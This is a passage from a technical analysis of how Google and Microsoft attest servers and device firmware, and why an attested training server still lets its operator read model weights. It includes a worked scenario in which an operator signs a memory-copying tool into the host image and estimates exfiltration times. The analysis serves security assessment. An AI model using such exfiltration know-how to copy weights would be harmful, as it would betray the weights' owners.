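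Suppose version 2 of the firmware has a serious vulnerability. Google releases version 3 and issues new machine credentials encrypted under the version 3 key. An attacker who keeps or reinstalls version 2 on a chip can't decrypt the new credential, even with complete control of that firmware, because the hardware never gives version 2 the version 3 key. When a machine uses its new credential, Google can conclude that its Titan chip started with up-to-date firmware.

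The scheme doesn't protect older secrets, because the vulnerable version 2 firmware can still get the version 2 key and decrypt anything encrypted under it. This is another reason for Google to revoke the old credentials. The scheme also can't repair a bug in the chip's read-only code or key hardware, since an update can't change either.

Google has contributed a similar feature to the TPM standard, and its latest Titan chips include the standard version, according to Google Cloud. In a talk summary published by the Trusted Computing Group, Chris Fenner and Jeff Andersen of Google explain that only Google's infrastructure can use Titan's special hardware, through proprietary interfaces, which is a problem when Google wants to use off-the-shelf equipment. To address this, they propose additions to the TPM standard that would let data centre operators get comparable protections from other companies'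 chips.

### Azure's Host Attestation Service

Microsoft's system starts with explicit attestation, in which the Host Attestation Service compares a server's boot log with Microsoft's policy. The service runs in a locked-down environment alongside other services that control how servers join the fleet. A certificate system confirms where each request came from and issues the server an identity if the attestation succeeds.

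A server that passes receives credentials that Microsoft has sealed to it and to particular values in its TPM's registers. Only that server can unseal them, so an attacker who intercepts them in transit can't use them. The server then uses the credentials to obtain further permissions step by step.

Much of the attestation policy concerns secure boot. The service checks the hashes of the lists of trusted and revoked software to confirm that the server was using the right lists. It also checks the signatures on the keys that control changes to those lists, because otherwise someone might leave the lists alone but keep the power to change them later. It then confirms that secure boot was on, since the lists have no effect unless they are enforced.

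Another check confirms that all debugging was disabled at boot. A debugger lets a developer inspect a program's memory, so it is also a convenient way to steal data. Microsoft says it is concerned about a "non-trusted party" getting this kind of access. The check prevents one way of reading a server's memory, but Microsoft decides which other tools the approved software contains.

According to Microsoft, the code integrity policy on a running server identifies approved software by its signing certificate or hash, and the kernel blocks everything else. The policy can cover ordinary programs and scripts as well as drivers. Microsoft chose to block unapproved software rather than let it run and raise an alert, because it judged that even a few seconds' delay could give an attacker a lasting foothold.

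Software must pass through Azure's build system to get an approved signature. The system runs security and quality tests, then signs the result with an Azure build certificate. A final test checks that the software satisfies the code integrity policy before deployment. This makes it difficult for a single engineer to install a private tool on production servers.

### How the two designs differ

Google and Microsoft differ mainly in when they check a server against policy. Google decides in advance what the server should run and seals a credential to that policy, which Titan enforces at each boot. Microsoft lets the server boot, examines the log, and then decides whether to issue credentials.

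| | Google's sealed credentials | Azure's Host Attestation Service |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy | Google, from the software it intends the machine to run | Microsoft |
| Who verifies | Google's credential service checks the policy, and Titan enforces it at boot | A Microsoft service in each cluster |
| What a pass gives the machine | Use of its machine credential, and through it the credentials for jobs | Sealed credentials, which it uses to get further permissions |
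| What a failure triggers | No work, followed by automated repair | No communication with the fleet, followed by an investigation |

The designs are closer than this suggests, because Azure's credentials, once issued, are a form of implicit attestation. A server can't unseal them if its registers hold different values after a later boot. The Trusted Computing Group describes this combination, in which a verifier examines a device explicitly and then installs a capability that works only while the device is in an acceptable state.

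The same framework compares one common arrangement to a passport. A citizen proves her identity to the passport office, and border guards then check only that the passport is genuine and belongs to her. Azure seems to follow roughly this pattern, with the Host Attestation Service as the passport office. The other services don't need to interpret boot logs, but they have to trust the issuer.

With Google's approach, a machine can open its credential without contacting a verifier, but Google has to prepare new sealed credentials whenever it changes what a machine should run. Microsoft's approach gives its staff a log they can study to see what went wrong, which suits the company's practice of investigating failures. But each cluster needs an available, well-protected verifier, because new servers can't join without it.

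### What happens when a machine fails

Google Cloud says that most attestation failures come from bugs in software rollouts, though a failure could also be a sign of an attack. For example, a team might release new firmware before the expected measurements have been updated, and healthy machines would then fail.

When a machine fails its integrity check, Google gives it no customer jobs until it passes, and the repair system automatically tries to reinstall its software. If failures rise during a rollout, Google's systems stop the rollout to keep it from disabling more machines, and alert the engineers responsible for keeping services running. If reinstalling doesn't help, Google reverses the rollout or releases a corrected version.

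Microsoft describes a more cautious procedure. A server might fail because it arrived from the factory with the wrong security settings, or because someone tampered with it in the data centre. In either case, Microsoft blocks communication to and from the server and opens an incident. Staff repair the server only after they have looked for the cause and for signs of compromise.

Google's method probably returns machines to service faster, which matters when a faulty release might affect thousands at once, but reinstalling the software may also destroy evidence of a real attack. Microsoft's method is more likely to preserve that evidence, but it takes more staff time for each failure. If Azure's failures have similar causes to Google's, most of that time may be spent investigating honest mistakes.

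Microsoft warns that a small mistake in a code integrity policy could block critical software and cause an outage. It therefore introduces changes in stages, first to internal test systems, then to servers that only its own product teams use, and finally to outside customers. If a change causes trouble at one stage, Microsoft reverses it. Every blocked file alerts an on-call engineer, who has to work out whether it was an attack or a false alarm.

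Researchers have found a similar problem in Keylime, an open-source attestation system that can keep checking a running machine's files. According to *PRA-TLS* (2026), Ruffin and colleagues showed in experiments that unexpected operating system updates could make machines that had not been tampered with fail Keylime's checks. They also found five vulnerabilities that let attackers avoid detection by the Linux measurement feature Keylime relies on.

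Fleet integrity programs are maintenance systems as much as defences against intruders. *Platform Integrity Attestation at Scale* (Andersen, 2021) lists the main goals of Google's framework as recovering from firmware vulnerabilities across the fleet and reusing engineering work across many kinds of hardware. Google has to do both without hurting the reliability of its data centres. An operator with these goals must be able to change the approved software on its machines quickly and without outside permission.

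### Whose policy the machine satisfies

The technology allows someone other than the operator to set the policy. The Trusted Computing Group treats writing the verifier's policy as a separate role, and lets one organisation hold several roles or several organisations divide them. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a cloud in which the customer supplies the list of approved measurements. Keylime compares each server's measurements with that list and can detect a violation in under a second. The customer's other servers cut their encrypted connections to a compromised machine within about three seconds of the compromise.

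Google and Microsoft each write the policy for their own fleets, check machines against it and use the result to decide which machines can safely take on work. Google decides what each machine should run, writes that into the policy and issues the credential. Titan enforces the policy, but Google designed Titan and chooses which policy it enforces. Microsoft writes Azure's attestation policy, runs the service that applies it and signs the software that its code integrity policy allows. In both designs, the check serves the operator's interests. Customers benefit too, but they don't set the conditions or check the evidence.

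## How network cards and other devices in the server are attested

A security chip in front of the main processor can establish what that processor booted, but a NIC, a BMC, an AI accelerator and a storage drive each run their own firmware. Someone who replaced the firmware on a NIC could presumably read or alter network traffic without changing anything the main processor measures. The BMC is also an attractive target because it has privileged connections for collecting debugging data from the processors, as Azure's chief technology officer, Russinovich, noted in 2022.

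The Open Compute Project, through which companies share designs for data centre hardware, lists unauthorised firmware on a network card among the threats to a server. Operators buy these devices from many suppliers. In *Attestation of System Components v1.1*, an Open Compute specification, Palmer (2023) writes that a cloud company might want to know whether a network card still has the firmware its maker installed, or whether a memory controller has the latest security patch. Palmer argues that purchase contracts alone can't settle this, so the server has to query each device.

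### Google's policy for each machine

Google uses the term disaggregated machine for a server with several separate roots of trust. One might measure what the main processor booted, and another what a programmable NIC booted. Google writes a policy for each individual machine, with an entry for every root of trust that the machine should contain. According to Google Cloud, each entry gives:

- the root certificate, from which the verifier can check the device's signatures
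- the hardware identity, which is unique to that one device
- the firmware that the root of trust itself should be running
- the measurements it should report for each boot stage
- a name for the root of trust and its physical location in the machine, which the automated repair system uses.

Google derives the policy from the software it intends the machine to run and a record of the machine's hardware, which it updates whenever someone swaps a part. It signs the policy and stores it on the machine.

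Google stores the policy on the same machine it wants to check because the job scheduler has to keep working almost all the time. If the scheduler had to look up every policy in a central database, an outage there could stop new work across the fleet. The policy's signature prevents a compromised machine from editing it.

The machine could still present an old policy with a genuine signature, perhaps one that allows a vulnerable version of the NIC firmware. To prevent this, Google gives each policy a unique serial number and revokes that number when it replaces the policy. Google sends the list of revoked numbers to its verifiers through the same system as its other revocation lists, and the public keys for checking policies come with each verifier's operating system. This lets the verifier do the whole check without contacting another service.

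The check itself goes like this:

1. The verifier fetches the policy from the machine, then checks its signature and looks for its serial number in the local revocation list.
2. The verifier sends a challenge to each root of trust, with a fresh random number called a nonce.
3. The BMC, or a similar component, passes the challenges to the devices and returns their signed responses.
4. The verifier checks that each signature traces back to the right root certificate, that the hardware and firmware identities match the policy, and that the response includes the nonce it just sent.
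5. The verifier compares the measurements with the policy.

Without the nonce, a compromised device could replay a response it had recorded while healthy. The BMC needs no special trust to handle these messages. A malicious BMC could discard or garble them, making the machine fail attestation, but it couldn't forge a device's signature.

The scheduler releases users' data and short-lived credentials for a job only if every device in the server passes attestation, even if the server has already opened its sealed machine credential.

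### The Open Compute model

Microsoft contributed Cerberus to the Open Compute Project in 2017, and the project's attestation specification still offers Cerberus messages as one of two formats for querying a device. *Platform Security Overview* (Andersen and Edery, 2021), a draft guide to the project's approach, describes a server in which every device has a component root of trust. A platform root of trust, usually on the main board, collects evidence from all the devices and can report on the whole server to an outside verifier. Either kind of root of trust can be a separate chip, such as Titan or Cerberus, or a circuit inside a larger chip.

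Andersen and Edery allow three ways of collecting the evidence:

- **Before the device boots.** The platform root of trust holds the device in reset until it has obtained the device's measurements. If they don't match its policy, it can keep the device in reset, restore its firmware or alert an outside verifier.
- **After the device boots.** This suits devices that can't answer questions while in reset. The platform root of trust may apply a policy itself or just pass on what it has collected.
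- **On demand.** The BMC forwards an outside verifier's challenges to each device and returns the signed answers. This suits a server in which no single component has both the connections to reach every device and enough of the operator's trust to judge them.

Google's scheme for disaggregated machines checks devices on demand, which has the disadvantage that a bad device is already running when the check happens. Palmer's specification handles this by letting the operator keep the whole server in a harmless state and put it into service only after the check. For operators who prefer to check earlier, it recommends that devices be able to describe their capabilities within 15 seconds of getting power, even if their main data connection is still in reset.

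Checking a long chain of certificates takes time, so a platform may cache a chain it has already verified. A rogue device could try to exploit this by presenting a genuine device's certificates, but it would then have to sign a challenge with the matching private key, which it doesn't have.

Under the specification, the operator decides which devices to trust. A strict operator can accept only measurements on a predetermined list. Palmer also mentions accepting a device the first time it appears, then requiring its later measurements to match the original ones. This would detect a change made to the device in the data centre, but a device that arrived with malicious firmware would pass indefinitely. The operator also decides whether the server repairs, isolates, disables or even admits a device that fails.

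### SPDM, the common protocol

A server might contain devices from a dozen suppliers, and a different way of answering attestation requests for each would be impractical. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) gives them a standard set of messages. DMTF, an industry standards body, maintains SPDM, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made it an international standard.

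DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) calls the party asking the questions the requester and the device answering them the responder. A typical exchange has four stages:

1. The two sides agree on a protocol version and on which cryptographic algorithms to use.
2. The device sends its certificates, and the requester checks them back to a root certificate it trusts.
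3. The requester sends a challenge with a nonce, and the device signs its answer to prove that it holds the private key.
4. The requester asks for measurements, and the device returns them with a signature.

The requester may be a component in the same server. If it is elsewhere, the BMC can relay the messages. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes a BMC that queries a device over the server's internal wiring and provides the results through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers remotely.

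SPDM can also set up a secure session, in which the two sides agree on keys to protect the data they exchange afterwards, but a device can report its measurements without one. NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025) lists eight commands that the company's networking devices support. They cover negotiation, identity and measurements, and none opens a secure session. Such a session would protect only the data passing between the card and the requester, so the traffic that the card sends to other servers would still need its own encryption.

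### What NVIDIA's network cards report

To judge a measurement, a verifier needs to know the correct value. NVIDIA publishes these reference values for its ConnectX network cards, its BlueField-3 (a network card with its own processors) and some other networking hardware. Verifiers can get the ConnectX values from an online service or along with the firmware.

NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Measurements* shows how a card's boot breaks down into stages. Each value is a hash:

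| Label | What the card measures | In the published reference file |
|---|---|---|
| M-0 | Security settings fixed in the chip's fuses and wiring | No |
| M-1 | The first code that an update can change | Yes |
| M-2 | The code that manages the next part of the boot | Yes |
| M-3 | The code that runs while the card is in use | Yes |
| M-4 | A list of further hashes | Yes |

The newer ConnectX-8 reports more information. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists firmware version numbers, a hash of the hardware configuration, separate hashes for the settings from NVIDIA and from the server's manufacturer, and debug tokens, which unlock diagnostic functions on a card.

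For each type of token, one bit records whether the token is in use and another records whether anyone has applied it since the last reset. The reference value is all zeros, so a token that was applied and then removed would still cause a mismatch until the card restarted. This matters because some debugging modes let a person read or change a device's keys, and DMTF advises against trusting a device in such a mode.

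NVIDIA both vouches for the cards' identities and supplies the measurements they should report. An outsider can therefore compare a card's evidence with NVIDIA's values instead of asking the operator which firmware is acceptable. But the outsider then depends on NVIDIA for both the identities and the measurements, and still needs the operator to let an attestation challenge reach the card.

### Caliptra

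Many devices need a root of trust, and if every chip maker designed its own, operators would have to assess each design separately. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that a manufacturer can build into a processor, accelerator, NIC or storage controller. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft post (Bryankel, 2025). The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, hosts it.

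Caliptra sits on the same piece of silicon as the processor whose firmware it measures, so an attacker can't bypass it just by tampering with the wires between separate chips. But according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the design isn't meant to protect against someone who opens the chip's package, and it leaves factory security to the manufacturer.

Version 1 of Caliptra provided identity and measurement. The device's boot code sends its measurements to Caliptra, which stores them and signs them with a key it derives through DICE. Firmware updates and recovery needed another component. Version 2.0, released in April 2025 according to Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems*, added a larger subsystem that can also handle updates and recovery. It also added signatures designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

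Version 2.1 followed in October 2025 and added a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on keys and a system for managing the keys of self-encrypting drives. The full subsystem has about 1.6 million logic gates, and cryptography and key storage account for roughly 62% of them.

Caliptra's specification requires the root of trust to measure a device's configuration as well as its code. It gives the example of a debugging feature that would let an operator read a customer's unencrypted data from the chip's registers. A verifier could reject a device with that feature on, but in a fleet integrity program the operator is the verifier.

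Device attestation may become easier for customers to check. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a specification that would let both operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates on a device, tied to the device's existing identity and measurements. Early adopters can use it through custom SPDM messages, and the project expects it to become part of SPDM 1.5.

### One mismatch among 18 devices

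A server might have one main processor, one BMC, eight accelerators and eight NICs, each with its own root of trust. Under a scheme like Google's, the policy for this server has 18 entries. The verifier sends 18 challenges and should get back 18 signed reports.

Suppose that 17 of them match the policy, but the fifth NIC missed an update and reports the hash of an old firmware version. The scheduler then gives the server no work, so eight healthy accelerators sit idle. The repair system uses the location in the policy to identify which card is at fault.

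The part of the report that fails to match also gives a clue to the cause:

| What fails to match | A possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Root certificate | The device is counterfeit or comes from a different maker |
| Hardware identity | Someone replaced the card without updating the records |
| Boot measurement | The card missed an update, or someone altered its firmware |
| Nonce | The device or the BMC returned an old response |

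In a server built on the Open Compute model, the platform root of trust could collect the 18 reports itself, keep only the one NIC in reset and let the rest of the server start. A training job that expects eight working NICs might still be unable to use the server. With this design, an outside verifier might need only the report from the platform root of trust, but it would have to trust that component to have collected and reported the measurements accurately.

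If each of the server's 18 devices independently passed attestation 99.9% of the time, all 18 would pass about 98.2% of the time (0.999¹⁸ ≈ 0.982). In a cluster of 1,000 such servers, about 18 would be out of service at any moment, along with more than 140 accelerators. Real failures are probably less evenly spread, since one faulty firmware release can affect thousands of cards at once.

### What a clean report from a NIC proves

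If all eight NICs instead pass, with fresh nonces and measurements that match NVIDIA's reference values, the verifier has good evidence that the cards are genuine and booted known firmware. For ConnectX-8 cards with current firmware, the attestation also shows that nobody has applied a debug token since the last reset. Only a review of the code could address whether the firmware has flaws.

The attestation reports don't establish that the cards encrypt the traffic passing through them. NVIDIA's lists for the ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8 have no entry for encryption. The ConnectX-8 does report hashes of its settings, but a match means only that the settings are the expected ones, and the list doesn't mention encryption among them. A card can run the right firmware and still send model weights across the network unencrypted.

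The reports also do not show that nobody else reads the traffic. Network equipment often has a mirroring function, which copies packets to another destination so that engineers can diagnose faults, and an operator could turn it on without replacing any firmware. The operator's software on the server could also copy the weights before they reached the card. It could also instruct the card to send them to the operator's own storage, and the card would keep producing the same clean report.

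## Why a machine can pass every check and still expose weights to its operator

A training server can have a valid machine credential, approved firmware and eight clean NIC reports and still hold model weights in readable form. It has to, because the accelerators repeatedly multiply the weights by the training data and adjust them slightly, and the known methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are far too slow to train a large model. The weights' secrecy therefore depends on who controls the parts of the machine where they are readable throughout training.

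### The path of the weights through a server

Suppose a training job restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from partway through training. The server has passed attestation but doesn't use confidential computing. One layer of the model moves from the operator's storage to an accelerator, then to other servers, and then back to storage in a new checkpoint.

| Place | Form of the weights | Who can read them there |
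|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted on the drive, plain while the storage system serves a request | Whoever controls the storage system or its keys |
| Host memory | Plain | The kernel, the hypervisor, and anyone who can run code with their privileges |
| PCIe link, from processor to devices | Usually plain | Host software, or a malicious device in the server |
| Accelerator memory | Plain | The training job, and host software that controls the accelerator |
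| Links between accelerators | Plain unless the design adds encryption | The accelerators, and anyone who can tap the links |
| NIC | Plain on arrival from the host | Host software and the card's firmware |
| Network | Encrypted if the operator has turned encryption on | The hosts at both ends, or anyone who controls a switch if the traffic is plain |
| New checkpoint | Plain in host memory, then encrypted on the drive | The same parties as for host memory and storage |

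Operators do protect some of these places against thieves. Google's *Titanium hardware security architecture* describes some machines in edge data centres that encrypt their memory modules even without confidential computing. A thief who freezes a module and carries it away gets only encrypted data. But the processor decrypts memory for the software it is running, including the hypervisor.

Google worries about "screamers", malicious devices on the PCIe link that read and write arbitrary data. Its firmware configures the server to limit which memory each device can reach, and Google is adding link encryption as industry support matures. These measures restrict rogue devices, but host software can still read a layer of weights before it crosses the link.

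The links between accelerators are harder for an outsider to assess. Google encrypts customer data inside its networks by default, but its account of that encryption excludes the very fast links inside its AI supercomputers: NVLink for GPUs (the most common accelerators) and ICI for Google's own TPUs. Google says some of its machine-learning infrastructure uses proprietary transport security but does not identify which.

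The checkpoint may be the easiest target because it contains the whole model and the operator already stores it. An operator that manages the storage keys could decrypt the checkpoint without touching the training servers.

### The substitution test

One way to learn what a security check protects is to change one thing and see whether the check detects the change. Suppose an operator decides to read the weights. Its engineers write a small tool that copies chosen regions of memory to a storage server, and they add it to the host image, the package of system software that every training server boots. Reviewers approve the change, the build system signs the image, and the operator rolls it out like any other release.

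Each check then gives the following result:

- **Identity:** The server has the same genuine security chip as before, so it passes.
- **Measurement:** The hash of the image has changed, but the operator has put the new hash in its policy, so the two match.
- **Sealing:** In a fleet like Google's, the operator seals a new credential to the new image, so the security chip decrypts it at the next boot.
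- **Admission:** The other machines accept the new credential. In a fleet like Azure's, the boot log matches the updated policy, and the code integrity policy allows the tool because it has a valid build certificate.
- **Devices:** Nobody has changed the NICs, the BMC or the accelerators, so their reports match too.

Azure also requires that debugging was off at boot, but that wouldn't catch an ordinary signed program with kernel privileges.

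If one server missed the rollout, it would still run the old image, without the tool. It couldn't open the new credential, and the operator has revoked the old one, so the fleet integrity program would shut out the only server in the fleet that couldn't copy the weights.

A machine that exposes weights to its operator can pass every check without any malfunction, because integrity means that the machine is in the state its operator intended. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) describes attestation as a game that the adversary wins if the system is corrupt and the party judging the evidence accepts it anyway. By the operator's standards, the system is not corrupt. The weights owner, who does not judge the evidence, would presumably disagree.

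Google runs something close to this test to find cryptocurrency miners and rootkits. Its Virtual Machine Threat Detection service reads the memory of customers' virtual machines from the hypervisor. According to Google, it scans each covered machine right after creation and then every 30 minutes, without pausing it or running any software inside it. Customers on the premium tier of Google's security product get the scans by default and can turn them off. In Help Net Security's *Google announces threat detection for virtual machines in its cloud*, product manager Timothy Peacock explains that "we could instrument the hypervisor".

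Google's threat scanning shows that an approved hypervisor on an attested fleet can read a customer's memory. A hypervisor that copied weights instead of scanning for threats could pass the same checks. Google discloses the scanning, automates the processing, and says it analyses only what it needs to detect threats. The service is useful, and nothing suggests that Google uses it to look for weights. It can't scan confidential virtual machines.

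### The operator's four powers

The substitution works because the operator has four powers at once:

1. It writes the policy, so it decides which measurements count as good.
2. It signs code, so it can make its own tool look as legitimate as any other release.
3. It runs the verifier, so it decides whether a machine has passed and who else sees the evidence.
4. It runs privileged software on the host, so it can read the memory where the weights are.

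Taking away only one of the operator's powers over approval doesn't help much. If an outside body signed all code, the operator could still add a memory-reading tool's hash to its policy, which would be enough for a code integrity system like Microsoft's to allow the tool. If an outsider wrote the policy, the operator could ignore it when running the verifier. If an outsider ran the verifier, they could reject an image containing the tool, but they would first have to know that the new hash belonged to such an image.

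If the operator gave up all three of these powers and kept only its privileged host software, the outsider would have to approve a host image. An ordinary image has a way for administrators to log in and a hypervisor that can read guest memory. The outsider could insist on an image without these functions, but would also have to be sure that nobody could add them later.

The operator can read the weights with its privileged software. Because it also controls policy, signing and verification, it can change that software without failing a check. Confidential computing limits that privilege by keeping host software out of the protected memory.

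### How many machines hold the whole model

Large training runs divide the weights among many machines, which limits what a thief could get from any one of them. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 2 TB. Spread evenly over 1,024 servers, or nodes, that comes to about 2 GB per node, or about a thousandth of the model.

But a node needs more than its share of the weights. Under a common method called fully sharded data parallelism, each node processes different training data through every layer of the model. Just before it uses a layer, it gathers the missing pieces from the other nodes, and it discards them afterwards. If the model has 100 equal layers, each is 20 GB, and by the end of one pass the node has held all 100 in turn. A tool on that node could save each layer as it arrived and end up with the complete model. The copy would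 be consistent, since the weights don't change until the end of the training step.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a real run of this kind, on 2,048 GPUs in groups of 128. The model also uses expert parallelism, which spreads a layer's specialised parts, called experts, across the eight GPUs of a node. No single GPU then has to gather all the experts, but the eight together should, so a single node would still receive all the weights.

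Pipeline parallelism instead gives each node a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. The node passes its results to the node with the next stage, so it never needs the other stages' weights. With 16 stages, each stage of the trillion-parameter model is 125 GB. If a stage fits on one node, 16 nodes hold a full copy of the model, and the 1,024 nodes hold 64 copies.

In real runs, a full copy of the model is spread over a similar number of nodes. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives 16 pipeline stages with expert parallelism of eight, so the whole model fits on 128 GPUs, or 16 nodes of eight. The run used up to 1,536 GPUs. *Dion3* (2026) includes a case study of Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. Each of the 16 stages uses 16 GPUs, so a full copy takes 32 of the 256 nodes. By contrast, *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) reported that a single node with 16 GPUs could train a model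 of up to a trillion parameters.

The number of nodes matters to an attacker who has broken into only a few, but hardly to the operator, which sends the same host image to all 1,024.

The copying would not take long either. A 400 Gb/s network card moves 50 GB per second in each direction, so 2 TB takes 40 seconds. The nodes in *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) have four such cards each, and those in *K2-V2* (2025) have eight, which would cut the ideal time to 10 and 5 seconds, respectively. The receiving storage might be slower, and a burst like that would interfere with training.

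The operator has time to copy the weights slowly, though. At 1% of one card's capacity, the copy would take about 67 minutes, and A.X K1's pre-training lasted about 73 days. The weights change during training, which is a small complication because the tool would need to save all the pieces from the same training step before sending them slowly.

A trillion parameters is no longer especially large. Kimi K3, whose weights became public in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). At 2 bytes per parameter, its weights would occupy 5.6 TB, and transferring them through one card would take just under two minutes.

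### Which insiders the programs stop

Google and Microsoft both say their integrity programs cover insiders, and they are right about most insiders. Google's Titan should catch a technician who swaps in malicious firmware, and Azure's build process should stop an engineer from running a private tool in production.

None of these people can change what the policy accepts. Someone who can change it, alone or with enough colleagues, doesn't have to get past the checks.

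Google's chips, for example, have debugging functions that Google describes as "necessary for business continuity" and as giving the highest conceivable level of access to data on a server. Google keeps these functions and has Caliptra report their settings. A technician therefore can't turn on a debugging port unnoticed, but Google decides which settings are acceptable.

Google makes a similar distinction in describing its architecture. It says Titan establishes a machine's identity, verifies that the expected programs are running, and prevents an attack from surviving a reboot, while confidential computing enclaves provide isolation from "administrative human access." If an attacker breaks out of one virtual machine to attack others on the same server, Google says confidential computing stops the attacker from reading data in use, and Titan and Caliptra stop the attacker from keeping a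 foothold.

One exception is Google's claim that its Titanium offload processors, dedicated chips that handle encryption for storage and networking, help ensure that administrators have no access to customers' environments. Google says staff can reach customer data only through defined interfaces. This may well keep individual administrators out, but Google defines the interfaces and controls the software on both sides of them, so the company could change the restriction.

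Google and Microsoft also use enclaves to protect some of their own most sensitive services. Google runs the services that authorise access and issue keys inside enclaves to isolate them from people with full administrative rights on the machine. Titan already checks the fleet these machines belong to, so Google evidently thinks an approved boot is not enough. Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* similarly says that a TEE keeps anyone on the host server away from customers' secrets.

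ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, distinguishes confidential computing from measured boot by what a customer has to trust. Confidential computing aims to remove the need to trust the boot firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor. With measured boot, the customer still has to trust all three but gets evidence that they are the approved versions.

### Where the keys get used

Operators also encrypt data in storage (at rest) and on the network (in transit). Encryption keeps data from anyone who lacks the key, so the protection a weights owner gets depends on where each key is used and who controls that place.

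According to Google, its storage systems break files into chunks and encrypt each chunk with a separate key. They store that key beside the chunk, in a form that only a central service called Keystore can decrypt. Reading a checkpoint then works like this:

1. The training job asks the storage system for the file.
2. The storage system finds the chunks and sends their encrypted keys to Keystore.
3. Keystore checks that the storage system may use these keys, decrypts them and sends them back.
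4. The storage system decrypts the chunks and passes the data to the job.

Keystore logs every use of a key, and the top-level key exists only in the memory of a few dedicated machines and in backups kept in safes that few employees can open. Someone who steals a drive cannot read the data on it. But the encryption system is designed to deliver readable data to authorised services, and Google decides which services are authorised. By default, Google also owns and manages the keys.

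Customers can supply their own encryption keys for Google's Cloud Storage, but Google's systems have to receive the keys to use them. Google's *Customer-supplied encryption keys* explains that the storage system keeps the key in memory until the operation is complete. Key material can also be in the memory of the hypervisor and of the systems that manage clusters. Google allows access to that memory only by exception, such as during an incident, but it can still reach the keys when it decides it has a reason.

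The threat detection service can't scan disks encrypted with customer keys, but it can still scan memory, presumably because the data there is already decrypted.

Google has a stricter option, Confidential Mode for Hyperdisk, which confines the disk's key to a TEE and a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design. Visinescu (2024), in *Confidential Mode for Hyperdisk*, found no way for the unencrypted key to escape. The review took ten person-days and relied on Google's design documents, without source code.

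The review's two goals concerned the key. It describes a process in which Google's Hyperdisk software sends data into the TEE for encryption or decryption and then passes the result on, so the software appears to handle the data in readable form. Visinescu concludes that users can be sure that only they can access their data. This conclusion goes further than the findings support, at least for data moving between the virtual machine and the TEE.

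The offload processors encrypt data as it leaves a server for a disk or the network, so a person who taps a cable or takes over a switch sees only encrypted traffic. They also reduce the number of components that handle readable data. However, the host gives them the data unencrypted, so a tool that reads the host's memory could copy the weights before they are encrypted. The weights become readable again on the receiving server.

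Microsoft's Azure Integrated HSM, the chip that guards keys in new Azure servers, goes further in protecting them. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* says the chip generates, stores and uses keys internally and is designed so that they never appear in host or guest memory. If that works, a tool that reads memory would not find the keys there.

The operator might still find the weights even when a chip protects the decryption key. Microsoft lists the chip's supported operations as encryption, decryption, signing and key derivation, none of which can train a neural network. A job that used the chip to decrypt a checkpoint would therefore receive the weights in ordinary memory and send them on to the accelerators. Anyone who copied the weights from that memory would not need the key.

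The chip would be more useful to a weights owner if paired with a confidential virtual machine, which could also protect the decrypted data. Microsoft originally announced that the chip would serve both confidential and general-purpose virtual machines, but now says in its documentation that confidential ones aren't supported. This may change, since the chip supports an industry standard for connecting devices securely to TEEs.

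Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* describes a service for organisations that need the hardware holding their key to be physically outside Azure data centres. A weights owner could use it to prevent future decryption by withdrawing the key. But the weights are already decrypted while a job is running, and withdrawing the key does not affect any copy somebody has already made.

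In the presentation *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, Kelly (2025) treats data at rest, in transit and in use as separate problems. Disk encryption protects data at rest, and network encryption protects data in transit. For data in use, which includes weights during training, Kelly's solution is a TEE.

### What shared evidence would prove

An operator could also share its boot logs, device reports and signatures with the weights owner, which would be better than a bare promise. But if the operator did this after the substitution, the evidence would prove that a genuine server had booted the image containing the memory-reading tool.

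The owner might not realise this, because a hash doesn't reveal what is in an image. To find out, the owner would need the source code and a way to confirm that it produces an image with the same hash. Somebody would have to review that code for every release.

An owner who could inspect all the code on an ordinary host would probably find that the operator can read the weights. Thomas and colleagues write that attestation "discloses rather than defeats" attacks. For example, if the operator added a tool halfway through a training run, the owner could notice the changed measurement and stop sending data, but by then the tool might already have copied the weights.

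A boot log also doesn't record what administrators do after the server starts. Thomas and colleagues built a system that measures the Linux kernel again while it runs, with a performance overhead of about 1.3%. Those measurements could reveal a rootkit that arrived after boot, but they wouldn't help against a tool in the approved image, because the verifier is set up to accept it.

The first design rule of fleet integrity programs is to make the property that matters depend on only a few parts of the system, all of them measurable. Secrecy on an ordinary host depends on every program with kernel privileges and every person who can start one. Measuring all of these would be a lot of work, and reviewing them would be even more.

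Microsoft argues that its hardware makes trust "verifiable rather than contractual", because customers and regulators can check cryptographically that approved hardware, firmware and configurations are in place. It has also published the Integrated HSM's firmware and an independent audit, which give outsiders a much better basis for judging that chip than a hash alone would. But these don't cover the rest of the host's software, and Microsoft decides what counts as approved.

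Customers can already set their own attestation policy for some of their workloads. Microsoft's Azure Attestation, which itself runs in a TEE, compares evidence from an enclave with a policy the customer defines. It also receives boot measurements from ordinary virtual machines with a virtual TPM, but these describe the virtual machine, not the host beneath it. A customer's policy is more useful for an enclave, because the processor is supposed to keep the host out of the enclave's memory whatever image the host has booted.

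## How far clouds go in barring their own staff from customer data

A cloud company can write its host software without any function that would let an employee read customers' memory. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built servers this way since 2017. Its staff cannot log in to these servers and have no command that returns a customer's data. But AWS writes and signs the software, so the design protects the owner of model weights much better against AWS's employees than against AWS itself.

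### How Nitro removes the login

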